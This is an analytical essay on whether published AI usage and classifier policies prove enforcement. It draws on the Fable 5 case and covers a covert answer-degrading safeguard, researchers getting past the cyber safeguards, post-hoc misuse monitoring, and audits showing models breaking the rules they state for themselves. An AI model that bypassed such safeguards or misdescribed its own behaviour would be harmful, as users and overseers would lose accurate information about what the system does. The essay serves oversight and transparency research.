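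Anthropic's launch post warned that the classifiers would catch harmless requests and that "most requests related to biology and chemistry" would fall back to another model. Someone who hadn't read that warning and knew only that the filter was meant to stop bioweapons would have expected it to be much narrower. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a downgrade to Opus. By the time the article was published, the question got a normal answer.

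Anthropic also wrote in June that the new safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes both correct and mistaken triggers. It is not directly comparable with the 0.05% Anthropic published in January, which was the share of harmless queries that a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons wrongly refused on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new safeguards also cover a much wider range of subjects than that filter.

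Counting flagged sessions instead of flagged queries can by itself make the rate much higher. If a session contained 20 queries and the filter flagged each one independently with a probability of 0.25%, it would flag at least one query in about 4.9% of sessions. A customer who expects 0.05% and then sees one session in 20 interrupted has been misled by the comparison, though the two figures could both be correct. The "less than 5%" figure is also not a false positive rate, because Anthropic did not say how many of the flagged sessions were harmless.

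### The restriction that users could not see

The launch post's list of filtered subjects omitted the development of frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of a 319-page system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that it would also limit Fable 5's help with this work. Its examples were pipelines for the first stage of training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

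Willison's (2026) blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* preserves the original wording. Anthropic would make the answers less effective, with no fallback or notice, by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, or lightly retraining a small part of the model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the rest of the passage, in which Anthropic wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

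As far as anyone outside the company can tell, Anthropic did what its policy said in this case. It wrote that it would weaken some answers without telling the user, and it built a safeguard to do so. But users could not know whether the safeguard had acted on their own requests. A researcher comparing models on training-infrastructure tasks might have recorded the weakened answers as the best Fable 5 could do, and an engineer might have spent days following bad advice.

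People who read only the launch post had even less chance of noticing. Anthropic promised in that post to tell users about every fallback, and said that in sessions without one, Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. Sessions with secretly weakened answers had no fallback, so the claim about performance was false for them. Anthropic estimated that these sessions were rare, but users couldn't check that estimate either.

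In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because attackers can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one could have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives". This reasoning has some merit, since attackers can learn from each fallback notice which wording to avoid. But hiding the safeguard also prevents the complaints that would reveal its mistakes. The Opus 4.7 users knew something had gone wrong because they got an error message, whereas someone wrongly flagged by the hidden safeguard would just have thought the model was not very good.

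The reaction came within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected responses from people who often disagree with one another. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote of "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

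Late on June 10, Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Requests that the safeguard flagged would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, so the change did not address Howard's objection, and Willison wrote that he would have preferred the company to drop the restriction. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

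The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the reversal under June 11 and lists the passages that changed. But the company rewrote the main passage without keeping the old text alongside it, so anyone who wants the original wording has to find it in a blog.

Under the new wording, "visible" also means different things to different customers. People using Anthropic's apps see which model answered. API developers get a block by default, with a reason and a category, and have to set up any fallback themselves. In its developer guide, Anthropic lists "cyber", "bio" and "reasoning_extraction" as categories but warns that the details can be missing. Without them, a developer knows that a classifier acted but not which rule it was supposed to enforce.

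### Suspension, redeployment and a longer list of rules

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government applied export controls to it and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

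Anthropic argues that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous. It found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It explained the incident through what it calls a safety margin, meaning that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. A jailbreak that reaches only into this margin gets an answer that the classifiers block only as a precaution.

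The explanation is plausible, though it also suits Anthropic. The company reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, but by then Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported technique, so the government's decision doesn't show whether the original filter was good enough.

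An official reading the launch post in June would have had trouble making this distinction. Anthropic had written that its classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making "any progress" on a set of offensive cyber tasks. It noted alongside the results that nobody had tried to evade the safeguards in those tests, and said elsewhere in the post that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It had not yet explained how far the margin extended, or which blocked requests it considered dangerous. Someone who saw the model produce exploit code could reasonably have concluded that the central safeguard had failed.

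Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't cover cyber misuse in general. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set a wider safety margin at the June launch than for any earlier model, so the redeployment added false positives to a filter that was already cautious.

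Anthropic then published a much more detailed account of what the cyber classifiers were for, expanding the two categories on the Opus and Sonnet help page to four.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until there are better controls on who has access |
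| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, installing patches | Allow, with some false positives |

Anthropic described these as the classifiers' current intended behaviour and warned that it might change. In the third row, the company is unusually frank in admitting that it knowingly blocks work it does not consider very worrying. A penetration tester could have learned from the list that Fable 5 was unsuitable for her work. But the list describes debugging as benign, so a programmer would also have had to read the redeployment post to learn that the newest classifier blocked debugging more often than before.

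The meaning of one rule in the list can change without anyone editing it. Anthropic aims to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. If a competitor releases a better model, some of those flaws become easy to find, and requests to find them move from high risk to low risk. The classifier stays the same until somebody retrains or adjusts it, so a filter that matched the rule perfectly in July could have stopped matching it by September.

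### The biology update

On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it rewrote the classifier's constitution to add detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology should now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5.

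This comes close to the retraining experiment that the research on rule blindness lacks. The large drop suggests that rewriting the rules can change a constitution-trained filter a lot. But new training examples or a different threshold could account for some of the drop, and Anthropic did not show the old and new constitutions side by side in the announcement or say which changes in the text changed which verdicts.

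The 85% figure is the fall in the number of fallbacks, so for every 1,000 before the update there would be about 150 after it. It doesn't measure how many of those 150 are mistakes or how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic says only that it verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. A biosecurity official could therefore learn little from the announcement, though it was useful to a health worker deciding whether to try Fable 5 again.

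Anthropic now described the original filter more clearly, writing that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked". This was slightly stronger than its June wording, "most requests". It did not claim that the launch filter had precisely targeted bioweapons work.

Some customers may have read the announcement and still had their requests checked by the old filter. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the new classifier reached the company's own services on August 6, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms "to follow". The page still had that wording in late October. Customers could not tell whether the update had still not reached those platforms after eleven weeks or the page was out of date.

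### Changes from September to December

When Fable 5.1 arrived in September, Anthropic relaxed its July rule and permitted all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. But because the new model was more capable at cyber work, the company also chose a wider safety margin for its classifiers and warned that they would continue to block some harmless uses. A developer who compared only the written rules would have expected fewer interruptions, even though the classifiers might have caused more.

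The Fable help page now lists frontier model development among the subjects that trigger a visible fallback, so ordinary users might find a restriction that first appeared on page 13 of the system card. The page also tells users to expect high fallback rates even for routine cybersecurity work, but doesn't give the rates. The omission matters to some customers because Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers block before the model has written anything. Anthropic explains that these categories have the lowest false positive rates "as of September 2026", which customers charged for wrongly blocked requests have to take on trust.

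Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, brought Fable-style biology and frontier-development classifiers to a cheaper line of models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 had neither kind of fallback. A toxicologist who upgraded from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could therefore find her questions sent back to Opus 5.

On October 6, Anthropic replaced the single exemption for security professionals with three levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a verified defender can analyse malware, an approved red team can develop exploits, and a small number of specialist teams can test systems such as power grids. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference remain forbidden at every level. Whether a request is allowed now depends on who sends it as well as its content, so a regulator can't predict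 the outcome from the list of forbidden activities alone. Anthropic still warns approved users that classifiers may block permitted work.

Two Anthropic pages contained conflicting information about this program. The October update extended it to Opus 5.5, but in early November the Opus help page still listed Opus 5.5 as unavailable in the program. A security team that relied on the help page could have decided not to apply for access it was entitled to. This was a documentation error that a perfect classifier would not have prevented.

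The most direct evidence of what the filters had missed came on October 16, when *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) described a monitoring method in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation just after replying. Anthropic had been running it since June and had publicly mentioned offline monitoring in July. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the method passes conversations on for further investigation but blocks nothing by itself, and that users do not see the judgments.

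On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Because the benchmark is another classifier, these figures don't account for harmful conversations that both missed. Zhang and colleagues write that since June the method has revealed "large-scale misuse not identified by other methods". They do not say which rules the misuse broke or whether any blocking classifier should have stopped it. But anyone who assumed since June that Anthropic's other safeguards were catching all large-scale misuse was wrong, and could not have learned this from the published rules.

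## Do readers take a published policy as proof of enforcement?

A published policy creates false assurance only if someone believes it and acts on that belief. Users, auditors and regulators are likely to infer different things from the text. They also differ in how much they can check and in how much a mistake would harm them. For ordinary users, the closest evidence comes from research on privacy policies, in which websites describe what they do with personal data.

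### What users infer

A privacy policy may state that a company shares its visitors' data with others. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) compares six national surveys in which American internet users judged what it means for a website to have a privacy policy. The Pew Research Center ran the 2014 survey, and the Annenberg School for Communication ran the others.

| Year | Statement, shortened | Share who wrongly accepted it |
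|---|---|---|
| 2003 | The site will not share my information | 59% |
| 2005 | The site will not share my information | 71% |
| 2009 | The site cannot share my information without permission | 73% |
| 2012 | The site cannot share my information without permission | 65% |
| 2014 | The company keeps everything it collects confidential | 54% |
| 2015 | The site will not share my information without permission | 63% |

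These percentages leave out people who said they were not sure. With them included, roughly 62% of respondents got the question wrong in 2009, 53% in 2012 and 58% in 2015, based on the sample sizes in the paper. A majority still got it wrong each time, but the steady improvement over the three surveys disappears. Better-educated and richer respondents did better, although the predicted share of wrong answers stayed above 50% throughout.

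Turow told the Pew Research Center that many people never read privacy policies but "simply look at the label" and assume it means the site protects their privacy. This belief may also affect how much data people share. Turow and colleagues cite experiments in which Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that people shared more data when they felt confident that they controlled its release.

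None of these surveys concerned AI, and the mistake they measured is only partly the one at issue here. Someone who thinks a privacy policy forbids sharing data is wrong about what the document says, and could find out by reading it. Rereading would not help someone who learns from a policy that a classifier should block mustard-gas recipes and concludes that it always does, because she has already understood the document. The surveys' more general finding, that many people treat the existence of a protective-sounding document as protection, probably applies to a parent who hears that a chatbot has a teen-safety policy. It applies less to a classifier constitution, which few ordinary users will ever come across.

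Privacy labels on apps are a closer match. Apple and Google require app developers to declare their data practices in a standard format. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Washington Post spot-checked Apple's labels in January 2021, found inaccuracies, and suggested that the labels gave users a false sense of security. A user could read an inaccurate label correctly and still be wrong about what the app does. A classifier policy misleads in the same way when the filter doesn't follow it. But a spot check doesn't measure how many people believed the labels.

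The same report includes a 2022 survey of 2,014 American adults that helps separate ignorance from false assurance. It found that 82% did not know that the main US health-privacy law allows exercise and fertility apps to sell their users' data to marketers. That figure includes 45% who said they did not know and about 37% who apparently believed the law protected them. Only the second group could have had false assurance. Respondents were not very trusting in general, since 80% said they had little control over what marketers could learn about them online. A survey about AI filters would also need to separate users who don't know what a filter blocks from those who wrongly believe it protects them.

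Users can correct some of their mistaken beliefs about a filter through experience. When it refuses a chemistry teacher's lesson plans, she learns about false positives within minutes and loses some time or a month's subscription. Missed violations are much harder to notice. A parent doesn't see the harmful answer that got through to a child, and testing the filter with forbidden requests may break the usage policy. So users are most likely to stay wrong about how often the filter misses violations, which is also where being wrong does the most harm.

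The usage policy may even make the person at risk responsible. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, argues that developers use these policies to shift responsibility for risky uses onto users. He writes that a rule against self-harm content makes sense for someone who wants to spread it, but not for a vulnerable person who turns to the model for help. The rule helps that person only if a filter or the model acts on it.

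### What auditors can learn

Professional auditors, outside researchers and the compliance staff of business customers should know that a published rule does not prove enforcement. But they have difficulty judging enforcement because developers publish many more rules than results showing how well those rules are enforced.

Klyman collected the usage policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, while the Technology Innovation Institute's had six. Klyman's figures don't support reading a long list as a sign of strict enforcement. Developers that let anyone download their main model often cannot see what people do with their copies, yet they listed 24.5 prohibitions on average, compared with 20 for other developers. Klyman suggests that an extra prohibition may burden a developer less when the developer can't enforce it against individuals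 anyway. Policies vary so widely that the difference in averages is too small to show that these developers pad their lists.

For evidence about enforcement, Klyman used the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose. Of 14 developers, 10 disclosed some high-level detail about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a justification. Google disclosed that it had never taken an enforcement action under its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Readers could not have inferred this from the policy. Klyman does not say whether Google counted automatic refusals as enforcement actions, so its filters may have been blocking requests.

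Those counts are now out of date. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 points out of 100 to 40. Changes in method explain part of the fall. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, some of the others became stricter, and the list of companies changed. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition prepared their own reports, but only seven did so in 2025, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Even so, several companies that appeared in both editions lost points, including OpenAI (14), Meta (29) and Mistral (37).

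Five of the indicators concern usage policies. A company scores a point for disclosing each of the following:

- who may use the model
- which uses it permits, restricts and prohibits
- how it enforces the policy
- statistics on how often it enforces the policy
- how the policy differs between regions

Companies did fairly well on this group, averaging 69%, and all 13 got the first two points, for users and uses. Anthropic scored all five, so it must have published some enforcement statistics. OpenAI, xAI and four others scored three, so each satisfied only one of the last three indicators. Meta scored two, so it got no points for enforcement. Enforcement is harder to track for downloadable models like Meta's, but IBM's model was also downloadable, and IBM scored four.

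The 2025 edition dropped the indicators on appeals and justifications, so it does not update the figures of eight and seven that Klyman reported.

Companies published lists of rules much more often than evidence that their safeguards worked. Eight of the 13 companies listed the safety measures they had built into their models in post-training (the later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour). Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published an evaluation of how well these measures worked, and no company released what outsiders would need to reproduce one. These measures change the main model and are not separate filters, so this is indirect evidence about classifiers, but it suggests that an auditor should expect to find a list of safeguards more often than a test of them.

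The Index can also mislead readers, because Wan and colleagues award points for disclosure, and a company can disclose an enforcement process that works badly. An auditor who cited Anthropic's full score on usage policies as evidence that its filters work would make the same mistake as someone who sees a privacy policy and assumes their data is private.

Auditors can check whether a policy is enforced by sending the filter test requests and comparing its verdicts with the policy. But Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for researchers in its usage policy, so an auditor could lose an account for testing the rules. If auditors skip the tests and take the policy as proof of enforcement, every client who trusts the audit will make the same mistake.

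### What regulators receive

Unlike users and most auditors, a regulator may be able to compel a company to provide evidence. According to Klyman, the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build on the models, but it does not require developers to enforce those policies. Neither did the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the US government. China's rules went further by requiring providers to act against illegal use, for example with warnings or suspensions.

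An official could have a complete set of policies and still not know how many forbidden requests got through. If she took the policies as evidence of control, she might decide not to order a test, and any resulting harm would fall on people who had never read them. Officials can also err by trusting the list of permitted uses. If a policy permits defensive security work, an official might not ask how often the filter blocks hospitals and power companies doing that work.

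### Why disclosure can fail

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways disclosure can fall short. The paper is about laws that require developers to describe their training data, but by analogy all three help explain what goes wrong with classifier policies.

A disclosure has a *specification gap* when it lacks the information needed to serve its purpose. Suppose someone wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her personal data. California's AB 2013 requires the developer to state whether its datasets include personal information, but that doesn't answer her question. Shen and colleagues say she would need to query the dataset for her own records, which no current law requires developers to allow. A classifier policy can have the same gap. A school may want to know how often a filter misses self-harm content, but the policy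 only lists self-harm as a blocked category. From a longer, more precise definition of self-harm, the school could learn more about what the developer intends to block, but not how often the filter misses it.

The *enforcement gap* is the gap between requiring disclosure and ensuring that the disclosure is accurate. Enforcement here refers to the disclosure rules, not to what a filter does to requests. Shen and colleagues use nutrition labels as an example. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products in random samples misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped using random samples to verify labels, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. If a regulator only collected classifier policies, their accuracy would likewise depend mostly on the companies that wrote them.

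The analogy overstates how hard it is to check a classifier policy. Outsiders can rarely work out what went into a training set by questioning the finished model, but they can send a filter a thousand requests and count how many it blocks. This is more like testing the vitamins in a tin of food, and the main obstacles are permission, cost and finding good test requests. Still, the 1994 result shows that people may not keep running a test just because they can.

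The *impact gap* is the gap between publishing information and changing what companies do. To close it, readers must understand the information, have another product to choose, and put enough pressure on the company to make it improve. Pressure can also produce the wrong response. After US law made sesame a declared allergen, producers listed it as an ingredient in more foods because over-reporting it reduced their risk of a penalty. A developer could similarly add categories to its hazard taxonomy that its filter barely detects. The list would look more protective, and customers comparing two services might choose the worse one.

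Shen and colleagues recommend helping journalists, academics and nonprofit groups interpret disclosures, since most consumers will not do it themselves. This worked with Fable 5, where specialist readers forced a reversal, but they relied on Anthropic having written the restriction down. They could not have learned from the document that a filter was missing requests.

### Are the policies public relations?

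Klyman suggests that some firms may publish usage policies to look responsible, since a policy costs them nothing unless they invest in enforcing it. Shen and colleagues cite a similar criticism by Zalnieriute, who calls disclosure "transparency-washing" when it serves large technology companies by creating an illusion of substantive change.

The pattern in the Index fits this charge. Every company published its list of prohibited uses, but only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, which takes more effort and may be embarrassing. But companies have other reasons to publish a list. A usage policy is part of a contract, so it lets the developer close the account of a customer who breaks it, and it may reduce the developer's liability for what the customer did. More than 40 of the 127 prohibitions that Klyman counted concern potentially illegal content, as one would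 expect if lawyers wrote the policies with liability in mind.

One of Klyman's arguments about developers' motives is weaker than it looks. He found that 26 of the 30 policies explicitly ban misinformation or disinformation, while 21 explicitly ban child sexual abuse material or other harm to children, and he suggests that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. But all 30 policies also ban illegal content, which already covers child sexual abuse material. Much disinformation is legal, so a developer has to name it in order to ban it.

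The charge is less convincing when a developer uses the policy to build or run its classifier. Anthropic rewrote its biology constitution when it wanted fewer fallbacks, so the text evidently affected how the classifier worked. Some disclosures are also hard to explain as public relations. Google gained little credit by reporting that it had taken no enforcement actions, and Anthropic did not have to announce that its other methods had missed large-scale misuse.

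A published policy can give readers false assurance even if nobody meant to mislead them. A sincere developer with a weak filter misleads a school as badly as a cynical one does. But the sincere developer is more likely to publish error rates when customers ask for them.

A stronger defence of the developers is that the people who make important decisions already discount unverified text. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommends "trust but verify", in which companies publish information and independent parties check their safety claims. US officials did something similar with Fable 5 by having government researchers test its safeguards. Business customers also seem to want more information than consumers do. The three highest scorers in the 2025 Index (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly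 to businesses, and Wan and colleagues think they may score well because such customers take on some of the model's risks. Amazon, which they also class as business-focused, scored only 39, so customer demand can't be the whole explanation.

This is reasonable evidence that some expert readers are sceptical, but those experts are not very independent of one another. Klyman and Bommasani both worked on the 2025 Index and the paper on disclosure fallacies, and Bommasani also worked on the California report. Both specialise in what companies disclose and leave out. A procurement officer choosing a chatbot for schools may have the same professional duty to be careful but lack their knowledge or time.

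Developers can help that officer by stating the gap themselves, as Anthropic did in its July list for Fable 5 and OpenAI did for gpt-oss-safeguard. These warnings weaken the charge of deception, but the privacy surveys suggest that some people will miss them because they rely on the label and don't read the document. The officer would be more likely to see the warning if the developer put the filter's miss rate next to the name of each category it says the filter blocks.

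## Is publishing a policy still better than keeping it private?

A developer could stop readers from misjudging its classifier policy by keeping the policy private. The argument for publishing is that outsiders need a stated rule to test a system against, and that they can hold a developer to what it has said publicly. Thezvi makes both points in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a blog post about the first version of OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. He writes that publishing such a document lets people know whether the company "successfully matched its spec", and that doing so "takes responsibility", even if the spec is bad. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI has since promised ChatGPT users "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior".

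Outsiders can test a classifier without published rules from its developer, since Kang and colleagues could test Llama Guard against the EU AI Act without any from Meta. But a published rule lets an outsider show that a system falls short of its developer's own standard, a standard the developer can't easily dismiss as someone else's opinion.

### Testing models against their developers' rules

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models follow the documents their developers publish about them. They divided each document into statements of desired behaviour. GPT-4.1 then invented situations to test each statement, wrote prompts for them, and used scores from earlier rounds to improve later prompts. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, checked a small sample by hand, and gave the prompts to 16 models from six developers. A judge model decided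 whether each response complied with the statement.

In their main measure, three-way consistency, the judge is a model from the same developer. They consider this a minimum standard because a company's model should at least follow the company's rules when the company's own model is judging.

| Developer | Rules tested | Statements | Prompts | Three-way consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's constitution, 2023 | 49 | 980 | 0.816 |
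| OpenAI | Model Spec, April 2025 | 46 | 920 | 0.759 |
| Google | Sparrow rules, 2022 | 23 | 460 | 0.64 |

OpenAI's score means that the judge approved about 76% of the responses. The researchers chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad responses, so the score doesn't measure how often OpenAI's models break the rules in ordinary conversations. Google's score is harder to interpret because the Sparrow rules come from a research paper about an earlier dialogue agent. The Gemini models may have scored badly on rules that Google never trained them to follow.

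Ahmed and colleagues also tested models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but only against the other companies' rules, because they had found no comparable document from these three developers. The tests therefore could not show that any of these models had violated its own developer's published rules.

OpenAI released the Model Spec into the public domain with some early findings on how well its models followed it (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a fuller test, with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. In one prompt, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The developer's instruction takes priority, so the model follows the spec only if it writes one haiku and nothing else.

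GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Because GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and the top scorer, it may have scored its own answers too highly. Guo and Wolfe checked the marking guides against human labels, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

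They acknowledge other limits. The test has fewer than three prompts per clause and doesn't weight them by importance, so an extra haiku could lower a model's score as much as a dangerous answer. The prompts also represent everyday use rather than attacks, which is reasonable for a document about general behaviour, but a similar test of a weapons filter would leave out the people the filter is meant to stop. Still, OpenAI released the prompts, so a sceptic can rerun them or write harder ones for the same clauses.

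### Asking a model for its own rules

An auditor who has no published rule could ask the model what its rules are. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, did this with four models, using the Symbolic-Neural Consistency Audit. For each of 45 harm categories, the models answered five questions about when they would refuse, when they would help, and whether a fictional or professional setting made a difference. A judge model sorted the answers into types, such as "absolute" rules, which allow no exceptions, and "opaque" answers, which are too vague to test. Mittal then sent the models test prompts in fresh conversations and measured how often their behaviour matched the rules they had given.

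| Model | Categories with an absolute rule | Categories with no testable rule | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.294 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 0 | 0.245 |

The best score is inflated because it excludes the 13 categories in which o4-mini gave no usable rule. The low scores may be lower than they should be, because a response counted as compliance if it had substantial content and none of 48 set refusal phrases. A refusal in unusual words could therefore be counted as a broken rule. Mittal also describes the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, as external to the models under test, although it is one of the four models tested.

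A larger problem is that nobody at these companies wrote the rules that the models produced. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated rule was to refuse all requests for religious proselytising, but it helped with them and scored zero in that category. DeepSeek may have no objection to its model helping a church with a leaflet. In that case, the mistake was in the model's description of its behaviour, and a customer could not accuse the company of breaking a promise it never made.

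An auditor also couldn't fill the gap by assuming that all developers follow roughly the same unwritten policy, because the four models gave the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories.

### What the audits miss about filters

These audits test whole models, so they are only indirect evidence about safety classifiers. A chatbot may refuse a question because of its training, an instruction from the operator, or a separate filter. When it answers a question it should have refused, auditors can't tell from the answer which safeguard should have stopped it.

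Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of a filter. They compared how 12 models handled requests in which two reasonable values conflict. Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless biology requests that Claude 4 Sonnet handled differently, including one for a study plan in synthetic biology. The researchers attributed these refusals mainly to the constitutional classifier that Anthropic had deployed with Opus. This is plausible, but the comparison alone doesn't prove it because the two models' training may also differ.

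Testing a classifier directly should be easier than testing a whole model, because a classifier outputs a verdict rather than open-ended text. Anyone can download Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard and compare its verdicts with a written policy. Hosted filters are harder to isolate, although the block notices that Anthropic sends to API developers help when they include a category. In either case, the auditor needs a policy clear enough to determine the right verdict.

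### Clauses that no test can settle

A vague clause lets two careful judges reach opposite verdicts on the same response. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models against the full Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them, o3 flagged 35.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

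In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response left both out while covering other science topics. One judge, o3, accepted the response because it contained no false statements, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that omitting established theories sacrificed accuracy. The spec includes accuracy as a standard but doesn't settle whether an omission can violate it. OpenAI could defend either verdict, so an auditor couldn't use this case to show a breach. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the judges would probably agree more often on ordinary requests.

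Judges can also agree with one another and still miss the purpose of a rule. The Model Spec tells models to help prevent imminent harm, but to do so with disclaimers and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. A developer that trained its model to pass this test might make it less useful in an emergency. The researchers found it straightforward to evaluate another clause, which says refusals should typically be one sentence long and never preachy.

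Two contradictory clauses are worse than a vague one because no response can satisfy both. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, looked for contradictions in the text of the Model Spec. They extracted 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and used a language model to search for situations in which two rules required incompatible behaviour. The search produced 13 candidates, and the researchers confirmed five by hand.

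In one of the five, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed straight into another program. One rule requires the model to translate without comment and another requires it to point out false premises, so the model breaks a rule whatever it does. A test that counted the result as a failure would record a mistake in the document as a mistake by the model.

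Classifier policies can have the same fault. Suppose a policy allows the history of chemical warfare and forbids production methods for mustard gas, but doesn't specify which clause takes priority. A historian's question about how armies made the gas in 1917 falls under both. The developer can cite the production clause if the filter blocks the question and the history clause if it doesn't, so no test could show that the filter diverges from the policy in this case.

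Publication helps with this problem too, because outsiders can't find contradictions in a text they haven't seen. Xie and colleagues reported all five to the Model Spec's developers, who responded positively and began internal discussions. Publishing a flawed policy can therefore be useful, as thezvi argued, if the developer is willing to correct it.

### Holding a developer to its word

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances" and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

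The FTC's standard for deception closely matches the three conditions for false assurance, but it is easier to meet in one respect, because the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually deceived. The FTC also considers implied claims and presumes that express claims are material, so a sentence such as "our filter blocks recipes for nerve agents" would carry some legal risk if the filter often let them through.

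The audience matters too, because the FTC would judge a teen-safety policy aimed at parents by how an ordinary parent would read it, and a constitution in a research paper by how a trained reader would. It also wrote that "accurate information in the text may not remedy a false headline", because many people read only the headline. So the caution in OpenAI's technical report might not make up for the promise in its user guide, if that promise misled a reasonable developer.

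The FTC applied this standard to a classifier, though not a safety classifier, in its case against Workado. The company sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was over 98% accurate on all types of text. In its analysis of the proposed consent order (*Workado, LLC*, 2025), the FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, while customers submitted marketing copy. In tests, the model correctly classified about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text.

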